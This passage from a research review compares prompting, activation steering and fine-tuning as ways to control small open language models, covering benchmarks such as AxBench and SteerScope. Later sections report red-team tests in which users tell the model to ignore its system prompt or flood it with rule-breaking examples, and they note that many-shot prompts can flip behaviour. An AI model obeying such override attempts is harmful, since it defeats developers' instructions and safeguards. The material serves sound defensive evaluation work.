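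The lengths clearly differ. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, a sycophantic prompt caused large changes at some tokens of the reply and almost none at others. The large changes tended to occur at punctuation between sentences and at branching points, where the reply could turn sycophantic or not. In a reply to the hiker, a branching point might come after "You're", where "right" and "mistaken" are both possible. The prompt can have little influence on the second half of a word the model has already begun.

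The effect also varies across layers. Some layers add almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question, while others act on many tokens. In eight of nine combinations of model and personality trait, the best layer for a single steering vector, as found in earlier experiments, was either the last layer with a large contribution or the one just after it. This may be why trial and error tends to settle on the middle layers, where one vector can replace everything the prompt would have done up to that point.

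### A separate strength for each token

Heyman and Vandeputte's own method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), keeps the single direction but lets the strength vary:

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = h_i + \alpha\,\lambda(h_i)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h_i) = \text{ReLU}(w^\top h_i + b)$$

Here $z$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the overall strength. The function $\lambda$ is a small trained detector that uses the token's activation to set how much of the vector to add. When $\lambda$ is zero, the token's activation doesn't change. The activation plausibly contains the information $\lambda$ needs, because a token takes in the prompt through attention, and how much it takes in depends partly on its own activation.

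One version of PSR edits a single layer. Another edits every layer, with a separate vector and detector for each. Heyman and Vandeputte train both versions with two objectives. One makes the steered activations match the prompted ones:

$$\min \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \left\lVert h^{\text{new}}_{\ell,i} - h^{\text{prompted}}_{\ell,i}\right\rVert^2$$

For the single-layer version, the sum covers the steered layer and all later ones. The alternative is the usual objective for trained vectors, which makes the prompted reply as probable as possible. This requires only the right words, so the model can produce them through activations quite unlike those the prompt produces. In most of the tests, the training data leaves out replies in which the prompt failed or the text was incoherent, so PSR can do better than the prompt it imitates.

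For personality traits, they sometimes do. The scores below are out of 100 and averaged across evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Each method's strength was set so that its text is as coherent as text written under the prompt. All the trained vectors in the table were optimized to match activations.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
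| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength from token to token helped by 9 to 25 points when the method edited one layer. When it edited every layer, varying the strength made little difference, and constant vectors did slightly better on the smallest model. So for these traits, most of the improvement comes from imitating the prompt at every layer.

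Constant vectors can do this well because later layers partly correct for the same vector being added at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte found that, at the steered layer, a constant vector left activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did. In later layers, the steered activations became closer to the prompted ones than unsteered activations were, and the changes from steering began to peak at the same tokens as the changes from prompting.

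On AxBench, the benchmark of written concepts, the all-layer version of PSR scored 1.120 out of 2 with Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.075 for prompting, and 0.871 with Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.731. Constant vectors at every layer scored 1.053 on the larger model, so varying the strength was enough to raise the score above prompting there. PSR scored higher only because its replies expressed the concept more strongly (1.20 against 1.06). They were slightly less relevant and less fluent than the prompted replies. The training replies for this test also came from a stronger model than Gemma, which may account for some of PSR's advantage.

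### Where a single direction fails

Prompting does better than steering vectors on instructions about format, such as answering in JSON or avoiding commas. Heyman and Vandeputte tested 12 kinds of these instructions on four models and used a program to check whether each reply followed the instruction. The vectors in this table were trained to make the prompted reply likely.

| Instructions followed | Phi-3-mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
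|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector, one layer | 11.6% | 10.7% | 19.0% | 13.4% |
| PSR, one layer | 62.8% | 54.9% | 62.7% | 66.1% |
| PSR, all layers | 69.0% | 68.7% | 61.1% | 71.9% |
| Prompt | 72.5% | 66.8% | 61.8% | 85.7% |

With no instruction or steering, the models happened to satisfy the format 7% to 12% of the time, and the constant vector barely changed that rate on three of the four. Varying the steering strength matters far more here than it did for personality. But PSR still scored about 14 points below the prompt on Gemma 2 9B, the best of the four at following these instructions.

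Part of the gap arises because five of the 12 kinds of instruction include a detail that changes from one request to the next, such as the number of sections. PSR learns one vector for "divide the answer into sections", and that vector is the same whether the request is for two sections or five. Leaving out those five kinds roughly halves the gap on Gemma 2 9B, to 85.4% for prompting against 78.7% for PSR, and puts PSR ahead on the other three models.

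The rest probably reflects the limits of a single direction. A JSON reply needs a brace at one point, a quotation mark at another and a colon after that. Suppose the prompt changes one token's activation by $(2,0)$ and another's by $(0,2)$. PSR can only add multiples of one vector. If that vector is $(1,0)$, it matches the first change exactly and misses the second. If it is $(1,1)$, the best PSR can do is add $(1,1)$ to both tokens. With any single direction, at least half of the total squared change remains.

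The training results support the same conclusion. For several kinds of instruction, training PSR to match the prompted activations barely brought its activations closer to them. Training it to produce the right words worked better in most cases, so PSR can follow a format instruction without reproducing the prompt's effect inside the model. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest giving PSR several directions per layer.

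Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different method in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*. They give a model the same texts or images under two prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?", and look for a single rule that turns one set of activations into the other. They first try a constant shift, which is the change a steering vector makes. They then allow rotation and uniform stretching, then separate stretching along each axis, then an affine map (which can mix any dimensions), and finally a small neural network.

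Across six models, a shift plus rotation and uniform stretching explained much of the change in activations between two prompts. But when Cheng and Kriegeskorte replaced the last token's activation with its mapped version, an affine map was the simplest one that nearly restored the way the second prompt groups the inputs, and the model's answers also improved.

A shift isn't enough because, to report emotions instead of topics, the model has to move its representations of happy stories closer together and away from those of sad ones. Adding the same vector to every representation leaves the distances between them unchanged, and so does rotating them all in the same way. This argument applies to prompts that change the question. A prompt that only asks for a warmer tone may need no regrouping, which would fit PSR's better results on personality.

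### One edited token in place of an added one

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) ask whether changing the activation of an existing token can have the same effect on a single attention head's output as adding a token to the prompt.

A head's output is a weighted mix of what it copies from each token, known as the token's value. Let $t$ be the last token of the original input and $p$ a token added after it. Before the head divides by the total, their weights are $a_t$ and $a_p$. For an edited $t$ to replace the pair, it needs

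$$a_t' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v_t' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

If the weights are 3 and 1 and the values are $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$, the edited token needs a weight of 4 and a value of $(3,1)$. The other tokens contribute the same as before, so the head's output doesn't change.

The difficulty is that a token's weight and value both come from the same activation. A push that gives the right value will usually give the wrong weight. Zhu and Zhu prove that an exact match exists if there is some direction $z$ that changes the weight but not the value:

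$$W_V z = 0, \qquad (W_Q h)^\top W_K z \ne 0$$

where $h$ is the activation of the token that is reading the context. The required push is then

$$r = \frac{a_p}{a_t + a_p}\,(h_p - h_t) + c\,z$$

The first part moves $t$ some of the way towards $p$, which produces the right value. The number $c$ is set to whatever size corrects the weight. A head normally reduces an activation of thousands of numbers to a value of perhaps a hundred numbers, so $W_V$ maps many directions to zero and the condition is probably easy to meet.

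The same steering vector also works for other tokens that attend to the context, provided their queries ($W_Q h$) don't differ from the original token's query in one or two particular directions. If they do, the error grows at most in proportion to the difference. Each extra prompt token can add another restriction, so longer prompts are harder to match. Measurements on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, followed this pattern.

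None of this proves that prompting and steering are equivalent for a whole model. All the heads in a layer read the same edited activation, so a push that works for one head may be wrong for another, and sometimes no single push works for all of them. The edit also changes the input to later layers, while the proof holds the other activations fixed. Finally, the push depends on the prompt and context, whereas developers want a vector they can reuse. Zhu and Zhu found that their constructed push and an ordinary difference-in-means vector for safety pointed in partly similar directions, which is encouraging, but the two were far from matching.

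Ordinary steering may not use both parts of this mechanism. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied vectors that make models refuse. They froze all the attention weights, so that steering could affect what the heads copied but not which tokens they copied from. Performance fell by only 8.83% across three model families. Refusal vectors therefore seem to work mostly through the values, while the push in the theorem generally has to change both the values and the attention weights. The two results are compatible because the theorem shows only that a suitable push exists.

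### Steering only the first few tokens

A prompt comes before the reply but can affect all of it. Zhu and Zhu therefore tested whether a steering vector could also work when applied only briefly. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds an ordinary steering vector at the final token of the input, and sometimes at the next four tokens, but not during the rest of the reply.

The experiments used two sizes of Qwen3 (1.7B and 14B) and two of OLMo 3 (7B and 32B). The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, sounding positive, being polite, ending a maths solution with a boxed answer, and ending one with a plain answer. Each method used the strength that gave the most control on 50 tuning examples while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's score on a test of ability.

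Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control gained by steering every token in the reply, with a smaller loss of accuracy on general knowledge and maths questions. Steering five tokens tended to give more control than steering one but reduced accuracy more. Steering every token still gave the strongest control in some cases.

Whether prompting or steering worked better depended on the task. Prompts worked well for positive sentiment, politeness and boxed maths answers, while steering gave more control over refusals and plain-text answers. Models tend to box their maths answers, so a prompt asking for plain text has to override that default. However, the prompts were only a sentence long (one was "Respond politely and respectfully"), and more careful ones might have matched steering on those two tasks.

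Bao and colleagues, who train vectors to edit only a few tokens of the prompt, provide figures for what longer steering costs. They steered Qwen2.5-32B towards unrelated concepts while it solved school maths problems:

| | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|
| No steering | 97% |
| Prompt | 93% |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 79% |
| Vector on every token | 7% |

This test is harsh because working an unrelated concept into a maths solution is bound to interfere with the maths. Even so, the difference between the last two rows is very large.

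The two studies disagree about whether an ordinary steering vector works when applied to fewer tokens. Bao and colleagues argue that developers can't simply reuse one this way, because brief and continuous steering work differently and have different best directions. Zhu and Zhu did so successfully. The tasks may explain the disagreement, since a refusal tends to continue once it has begun, while a reply about the Golden Gate Bridge can easily drift back to the user's question.

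It is also unclear why the effect of a brief push lasts. The edited activation stays in the model's cache, where later tokens can attend to it much as they would to a prompt. Alternatively, the push may change the first few words, and the model may then continue in keeping with them. In Zhu and Zhu's example of a refusal, the model's first word after the push was "Sorry", which could be enough to produce the rest of the refusal. The answer-format tasks are harder to explain this way, because the format appears only after a long stretch of reasoning. Zhu and Zhu say their experiments can't separate the two explanations. A fairly simple experiment could do so by letting the steered model write its first few words, recomputing the cache from the text without steering, and checking whether the behaviour continues.

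### Examples as evidence and steering as a prior

A prompt can also steer a model with examples. If it contains 50 questions answered the way a narcissist would, the model will probably answer the next one the same way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) treats this as Bayesian inference. The model starts with some prior probability that a concept, such as a narcissistic persona, applies, and each example is evidence for it. Activation steering changes the prior.

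Let $c$ be the concept, $c'$ its absence, $x$ the prompt, $N$ the number of examples and $\alpha$ the steering strength. Then

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^{k}$$

The number $b$ is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering, and $\gamma$ measures how informative the examples are. The exponent $k$ lies between 0 and 1, so each example adds less than the one before. The sigmoid of the total is the probability that the model answers in line with the concept.

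Suppose $b=-4$, $a=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $k=0.5$.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability without steering | Probability at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 98% | almost 100% |

Steering always adds 2 to the log-odds, but that is worth 10 percentage points with no examples, 38 points with four or 16, and about 2 points with 64. It also lowers the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 16 to 4. In general, this crossover comes at

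$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b + a\alpha}{\gamma}\right)^{1/k}$$

Near the crossover, a small change in the prompt or the steering strength can reverse the model's usual answer. This matters for safety because attackers sometimes fill a long prompt with examples of harmful answers to make the model give another.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism, using up to 128 examples and a range of steering strengths. They fitted the four numbers at some strengths and predicted the model's behaviour at others. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities and 0.97 with the crossover points. The fit was about as good on three other models, including Llama 3.1 70B. It was weaker (0.87) for traits the model already tended to show.

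These correlations are impressive, but they are weak evidence about the mechanism. The measured curves are S-shaped, and an equation with four adjustable parameters can fit many such curves, especially when most of the held-out strengths lie between the strengths used to fit it. The fit also breaks down when steering is too strong and the answers become nearly random. Steering had no clear effect on one model, Phi-4-mini.

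The equation also describes averages. It implies that steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every input, but Braun and colleagues found that about a third of inputs move the wrong way. Because the terms are added together, the data can't show whether steering changes the prior or adds a fixed amount of evidence, since both would lead to the same predictions. Bigelow and colleagues call it a change in the prior because the shift doesn't depend on the input in their model. That wording is reasonable, but they didn't test it separately.

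### What would tell the accounts apart

In all three accounts, steering can replace some of a prompt's effect. They could all be right, because PSR describes changes in activations, Zhu and Zhu's theorem describes one way a head could pass such changes on, and the Bayesian equation describes the resulting answers. But they lead to different expectations about when to steer, how many directions a vector method needs, and what a vector represents.

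PSR imitates a prompt by intervening throughout the reply, with a strength that varies by token. Prefix Steering suggests that a brief early intervention might be enough to produce the later changes. Researchers could test this by steering briefly and then applying Heyman and Vandeputte's subtraction to the rest of the reply. If the changes peaked at sentence boundaries and branching points, PSR's varying strengths would reflect a consequence of the early intervention. If they didn't, brief steering would be changing behaviour by a different route than a prompt does.

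The evidence is already fairly clear that instructions such as "use JSON with these three fields" need more than one direction. PSR's results on format and Cheng and Kriegeskorte's maps both suggest this. The Bayesian account has one direction per concept and no obvious way to represent such instructions, and it has so far been fitted mainly to yes-or-no questions.

A more distinctive prediction of the Bayesian account is that, if a vector changes the model's belief about which task it is doing, the rest of the prompt should still determine how that belief turns into an answer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested this by keeping the task the same and swapping the answer labels. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but swapping the labels did not reverse the effect of steering, so the vectors apparently promoted particular outputs rather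 than a concept. However, the vectors were much larger than the models' natural changes in activation, and in one of the two models, three other vectors of the same length worked at least as well as the intended one.

Bigelow and colleagues' vectors must carry something more abstract than a preference for one answer label. In their persona tests, the matching answer was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a vector that merely favoured one word would have had no effect on average. Swapping the labels in these tests would show how much more abstract the vectors are.

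Inspecting the vectors is unlikely to settle these questions. Heyman and Vandeputte found that PSR and constant vectors, both trained on every layer, could produce activations close to the prompted ones while pointing in very different directions. Each layer's vector adapts to the others, so it needn't resemble the prompt's contribution at that layer. They recommend studying that contribution by leaving the prompt in place and replacing its effect one layer at a time.

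## Which method does best when they are tested side by side?

Prompting has the best overall record in side-by-side tests on small open models. A few recent activation steering methods score higher on the most widely used benchmark but do more damage elsewhere, and ordinary steering vectors score far lower than prompting. Both steering vectors and fine-tuning have beaten prompting when users try to talk the model out of its instructions. None of the comparisons below includes goal-directed dialogue training, so they can't rank all three methods.

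### AxBench

*AxBench* tests whether a method can make a model work a given concept, such as terms related to apple trees, into its answers to unrelated requests. The benchmark has four sets of 500 concepts, one for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts are automatically written labels for sparse autoencoder features at those layers. For each concept, the model answers ten new instructions, five to choose the steering strength and five to measure the result.

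GPT-4o-mini rates each reply from 0 to 2 for concept expression ($C$), relevance ($I$) and fluency ($F$), and the score is their harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

or zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give $3/(0.5+1+0.5) = 1.5$, while a perfect ordinary answer that never mentions the concept gets zero. An average can therefore hide very different behaviour. A method that produces a perfect reply half the time and fails completely the other half gets 1.0, the same as a method that is mediocre on everything.

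| Method | Average of the four sets | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.239 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.151 | 0.191 |

(LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations of some of the prompt's tokens, at four layers.)

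Prompting improved most with the larger model, by 0.34, while LoRA got slightly worse. Prompting relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, which is probably better in the larger model. Wu and colleagues later ran a similar test on Gemma 3, with longer replies and improved data. Prompting scored 1.49 and 1.55 on the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, compared with 1.23 and 1.27 for vectors trained with RePS, their preference-based method. The gap doesn't seem to close as models grow, at least up to 27 billion parameters.

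Some newer methods do beat prompting. The all-layer version of PSR, which imitates a prompt's effect on activations, did so on both Gemma 2 models, as did FLAS, which moves activations in several small steps. On concepts absent from FLAS's training, Jin and colleagues report that it scored 1.015 against 0.762 for prompting on the smaller model, and 1.113 against 1.091 on the larger. The lead on the larger model is tiny, given that the 95% confidence interval for the smaller model's score was about 0.05 either way. But FLAS was at a disadvantage because it used a single strength for every concept, whereas *AxBench* normally allows a separate choice for each.

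The prompts in these tests are not a very strong baseline, because a language model wrote each one without testing or revising it. Most of the trained methods used 72 examples of the desired kind of reply for each concept. A prompt optimiser such as GEPA could have learned from the same examples, but none of these comparisons includes one.

### SteerScope

*AxBench* measures only two side effects, lost relevance and lost fluency. Yang and colleagues built SteerScope, released in October 2026, to measure more. It tests 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models: 19 kinds of activation steering, two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning. Of its 15 metrics, one measures efficacy and eleven measure side effects. The other three measure how well a method carries over to other languages and how much it depends on its training data.

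The eleven side-effect tests include relevance, fluency, general knowledge, easy maths, following precise instructions, social bias, truthfulness, and both giving in to harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Yang and colleagues combine them into one number:

$$D(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{x_j(0) - x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}$$

Here $x_j(0)$ is the unsteered model's score on test $j$, $x_j(\alpha)$ is its score at steering strength $\alpha$, and $s_j$ is the range of the scale. (The sign flips for tests where a lower score is better.) Suppose relevance falls from 1.8 to 1.4 on its two-point scale, knowledge falls from 60% to 58%, and nothing else changes. The total loss is $0.20 + 0.02$, and dividing by eleven gives 0.02, so a serious drop on one test barely changes the composite.

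Most comparisons test each method at only one strength. Yang and colleagues test up to 14 and plot efficacy against the composite side effect, which gives a curve for each adjustable method and a point for each prompt. No activation steering method, at any strength tested, had a stronger effect than the prompt without also causing larger side effects. PSR had the usual trade-off between efficacy and side effects. At its best overall setting, it raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

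This result doesn't show that prompting is better than steering overall, because a weak vector can have a smaller effect than the prompt and also do less damage, which some developers may prefer.

Difference-in-means and the other methods that calculate a direction without training it generally had worse trade-offs than prompts and trained interventions. Some methods that look good elsewhere barely worked. For example, the method of Feng and colleagues, which edits a few selected dimensions and had raised accuracy on commonsense and maths questions, had no measurable effect on concept expression in this comparison. Yang and colleagues set it to edit only ten dimensions, which may partly explain the failure. It may also be much easier to nudge a model towards an answer it nearly gives anyway than to make it bring up a concept such as apple trees.

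### Prompts in one language, requests in another

Yang and colleagues also used the *AxBench* formula to test whether steering still works when the language changes. For 50 concepts, they gave the steered models the same instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows how much each method raised the score above the unsteered model's.

| Gain in score | 2B, English | 2B, other languages | 9B, English | 9B, other languages |
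|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.95 | 0.87 | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| FLAS | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Changing the language usually preserved the steered concept but often made the writing worse. On the smaller model, steering with the difference-in-means vector expressed the concept equally well with and without the change, but the loss of fluency more than doubled, from 0.26 to 0.58 points. Prompting kept all of its gain on that model and lost about 5% of it on the larger one. PSR did almost as well.

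### Why the benchmarks seem to disagree

The table also explains most of the apparent conflict between *AxBench* and SteerScope. Under the *AxBench* formula, PSR beats the prompt on both models in SteerScope too. The benchmarks differ because SteerScope counts damage that the formula leaves out.

On the 9B model, PSR lost 0.20 points of relevance and 0.10 of fluency, each out of 2. By a rough calculation, these losses make up only about a tenth of the total behind its composite side effect of 0.12. On the smaller model they make up about a quarter. These shares are approximate because the figures come from different sets of concepts. The rest of the damage is in knowledge, maths, safety and the other tests, which *AxBench* doesn't run.

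In SteerScope, FLAS loses to the prompt even on the *AxBench* formula, so its result needs another explanation, which is probably the amount of training data. Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on about 16,000 concepts. When they used smaller training sets, it overtook prompting only once the set reached somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. Yang and colleagues trained it on 500. Their prompts also came from a different language model and may have been better.

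PSR's lead also depends on the amount of training data. When Yang and colleagues cut the training set from 144 labelled examples per concept to 24, the prompt did better than PSR, with gains of 0.79 on the smaller model and 1.06 on the larger, compared with 0.63 and 0.91 for PSR.

### Do the weights, the judge or the concepts decide the result?

Giving all eleven side effects equal weight is an arbitrary choice, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. They checked how often some other method, at some strength, had both a stronger effect than the prompt and a smaller composite side effect. This never happened with nearly equal weights, and it happened less than 0.2% of the time when every set of weights was equally likely. When a few tests got most of the weight, it happened 11% of the time on the smaller model and 8% on the larger. The result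 is therefore robust for a developer who cares about side effects in general, but one who cares about only one or two of them should check those directly.

Reweighting can't correct for the choice of tests or their scales. The maths problems all come from the easiest level of their benchmark. A model that had lost all its knowledge would still score about 25% on the four-option questions by guessing, while relevance and fluency scores can fall to zero.

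The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a weaker point. *AxBench* compared it with five people who each rated 30 replies. Its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, and their ratings correlated with each other at 0.57. The judge is therefore about as good as one more human rater, but the human raters didn't agree very closely. Averaging over thousands of replies removes random errors but not any consistent bias. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found several replies that matched the target concept but got a concept rating of zero. In a small trial, Danish students tended to be more generous than the judge on some of the ratings. The trial gave no clear sign that the judge favours one method over another, though it was too small to rule that out.

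The choice of concepts matters a lot for sparse autoencoders. They may have done poorly in *AxBench* because their features don't steer well or because the labels describe those features badly. Jørgensen and Hansen tested the second possibility by relabelling features of Gemma 2 9B with the tags that people put on their own Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They matched a feature to a tag if the feature was active on posts with that tag and mostly inactive on others, then steered with the 50 best matches from each forum.

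With the new labels, features from several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. Prompting also improved and stayed ahead, probably because "baseball" is easier to write about than the convoluted description of an arbitrary feature. Much of the remaining gap was in relevance and fluency, since the features now expressed their concepts almost as well as the prompts did. Bad labels evidently explain a good part of the original result.

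The comparison with LoRA is less convincing because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from *AxBench*, where it had to learn the harder concepts, and didn't train it on the new ones. If simpler concepts helped both prompts and features, they would probably have helped LoRA too. Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend features for production. They describe steering with features as "*controlled* damage" and see research as its main use.

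### Where activation steering has the advantage

The clearest advantage of activation steering is that a developer can strengthen it, getting a much larger effect from the same vector in exchange for slightly less coherent text. In their personality tests, Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods at the coherence a prompt achieves and also at a fixed coherence of 80 out of 100. On Qwen2.5 7B, where the prompt scored 71.6, moving to the fixed level raised all-layer PSR's score from 83.9 to 96.8 and the ordinary difference-in-means vector's score from 34.8 to 74.8.

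Rewording a prompt can also change its strength, though less predictably. The one-sentence prompt in SteerScope tells the model to bring in the concept even if the result makes no sense. On the 9B model, it raised concept expression by 1.45 points, compared with 1.08 for the more careful prompt. This was a larger increase than any of the other 22 methods produced at their chosen settings, PSR included. But it also lowered relevance by 0.51 points, compared with 0.04 for the more careful prompt. Prompts can therefore have strong effects too, but a developer has to find the wording by trial and error and can't make fine adjustments.

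On the smaller model, a few steering vectors slightly raised accuracy on MMLU at low strengths. Reversing these vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the gain depended on their direction and not just on disturbing the model slightly.

Using a steering vector instead of a prompt saves little computation, just as it saves little memory. *On representation steering* estimates that a 100-token prompt adds about 0.06% to the computation for each new token when a 7-billion-parameter model has 4,096 tokens of context. A vector adds far less, but it comes with extra files and software to maintain.

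Resistance to users who push back is a better reason to choose it. Wu and colleagues tested how well each method keeps a concept out of the model's replies. They reversed the concept rating, so that avoiding the concept earned 2, and combined it with relevance and fluency as before. Prompting scored highest on every model when the requests were ordinary. They then tested 20 rules that a program can check, with users telling the model outright to ignore its system prompt.

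| Suppression score (0 to 2) | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests: prompt | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Ordinary requests: RePS vector | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| User attacks the instruction: prompt | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| User attacks the instruction: RePS vector | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

(The vector for the 9B model acts at layer 20. The two halves of the table use different concepts, so only the comparisons within each half are fair.)

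Under attack, the prompt did worse as the model got larger. Wu and colleagues suggest that models that are better at following instructions also follow the attacker's instructions better. Repeating the rule after the user's message lowered the score further, to 0.17 on the 12B model. The vector has no text for the user to argue with, but its scores also fell as the model got larger. It also has to be applied at the right layer. At layer 31 of the 9B model, it scored 0.52, slightly below the prompt.

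The attackers' other approach was to fill the prompt with examples of the model breaking the rule. On Gemma 3 12B, the vector resisted this much better than a prompt placed before the user's text, and about as well as one placed after it. However, the prompt placed after the user's text tended to leak its contents.

These advantages are real, but they were again measured against a plain prompt on an open model. Guo and colleagues showed with GPT-5-Mini that such attacks succeed much less often when a model is trained to rank the developer's instructions above the user's. Most commercial developers would learn more from a comparison of a steering vector and a prompt on a model trained that way.

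### Training a character into the weights

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, compare system prompts and activation steering with a more elaborate kind of fine-tuning. They wanted to give a chatbot a lasting character, and they tried 11, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately harmful ones. They trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) on each character in these steps:

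1. Write about ten statements in the first person that describe the character, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease".
2. Have a stronger model answer many requests with those statements in its system prompt, and have the small model answer the same requests without them. Train the small model to prefer the first kind of answer.
3. Have the resulting model write 10,000 reflections on its own character and hold 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself, then fine-tune it on what it wrote.

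One experiment tested how deep the character went by adding instructions to 500 requests that told the model to drop any role-play and answer as its "real identity". A separate classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters each answer came from. Models with only a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up much better than system prompts on Llama and Gemma, but did poorly on Qwen. The trained models were the most recognisable on average.

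An LLM judge also compared pairs of replies and chose the more coherent one, given the intended character.

| Comparisons won by the trained model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a system prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| Against activation steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |

The result for Gemma against a system prompt is close enough to 50% that it could be chance. On the other two models the prompted replies did badly, perhaps because a model that has just read ten statements about being sarcastic tends to exaggerate the sarcasm. The fluency ratings in *AxBench* and SteerScope cover grammar, phrasing and repetition, so they might not reflect this exaggeration.

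The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the stronger model that wrote the training answers in the second step. It may have preferred replies that resembled its own, which would favour the trained models. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges risks this kind of circularity and would like to see human ratings.

Maiya and colleagues conclude that training hardly affects general ability unless the character is meant to mislead. That is mostly right, but Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a candid, ethical character and to 47.4% with a loving one. Both drops are several times the margin of error, and neither character was meant to be less truthful. Ibrahim and colleagues found something similar when they trained models to be warm. Qwen gained over 10 points on another test, WinoGrande, so the training clearly changed more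 than its manner. Maiya and colleagues didn't run these tests on the prompted or steered models, so we can't tell from their study which method reduces general ability least.

Together with the suppression results, this suggests that prompting's weakness is that a determined user can undo it more easily than a change to the activations or weights. When the user cooperates, prompting has a strong effect and takes little effort.

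### What the comparisons leave out

The models in these tests are small and mostly old. The largest has 27 billion parameters, and Google released Gemma 2 in 2024. Commercial models follow instructions far better, which should help prompting, but outsiders can't test activation steering on them.

Most of the replies are short as well. When *AxBench* and SteerScope rate concept expression, relevance and fluency on the Gemma 2 models, each reply has at most 128 tokens and answers a single request. SteerScope allows up to 1,024 tokens for its maths problems and precise instructions. In replies of at most 128 tokens, a vector that acts on every token has little time to degrade the text, and the model has no time to drift from its prompt. Long conversations could therefore change the ranking in either direction.

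SteerScope also applies every single-layer method at layer 20. That is about halfway up the larger model but more than three-quarters of the way up the smaller one, where steering should be weaker, judging by earlier studies. In the *AxBench* tests of the 2B model, RePS vectors scored 0.756 at layer 10 and 0.606 at layer 20. The two layers were tested on different concepts, but prompting did slightly worse on the layer 10 set, so the layer 10 score probably isn't higher because of easier concepts. Single-layer steering may therefore work somewhat better on the small model than SteerScope's results suggest.

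The tests also use unusual targets, such as making a chatbot mention apple trees in answers about tax, which few developers want. These targets are convenient because a judge can easily see whether the steering worked, but the method that works best for them may not be the best for reducing sycophancy or keeping a tutor patient.

Goal-directed dialogue training would need a different test. A model trained to find out what the user wants might open with a question, and *AxBench* would score that reply zero unless the question mentioned the concept. A fair comparison would have to score whole conversations by their outcome and use the same goal for all three methods. Of the studies described so far, CollabLLM comes closest for conversations of this kind, but it compared the trained model with a single handwritten prompt and did not test a steering vector.

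## What is gained by combining the methods?

A prompt and a steering vector used together usually change a model's behaviour more than either does alone, with little loss in text quality at moderate steering strengths. Developers can also use a prompt or a vector during fine-tuning to keep the model from picking up an unwanted trait from its training data. This protection is incomplete, and a later prompt that resembles the one used in training can bring the trait back.

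### A prompt and a steering vector together

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, made vectors for instructions such as answering in lowercase or in JSON. These are difference-in-means vectors, built from requests with and without the written instruction. The steering strength depends on the token:

$$c = \bar z - h^\top u$$

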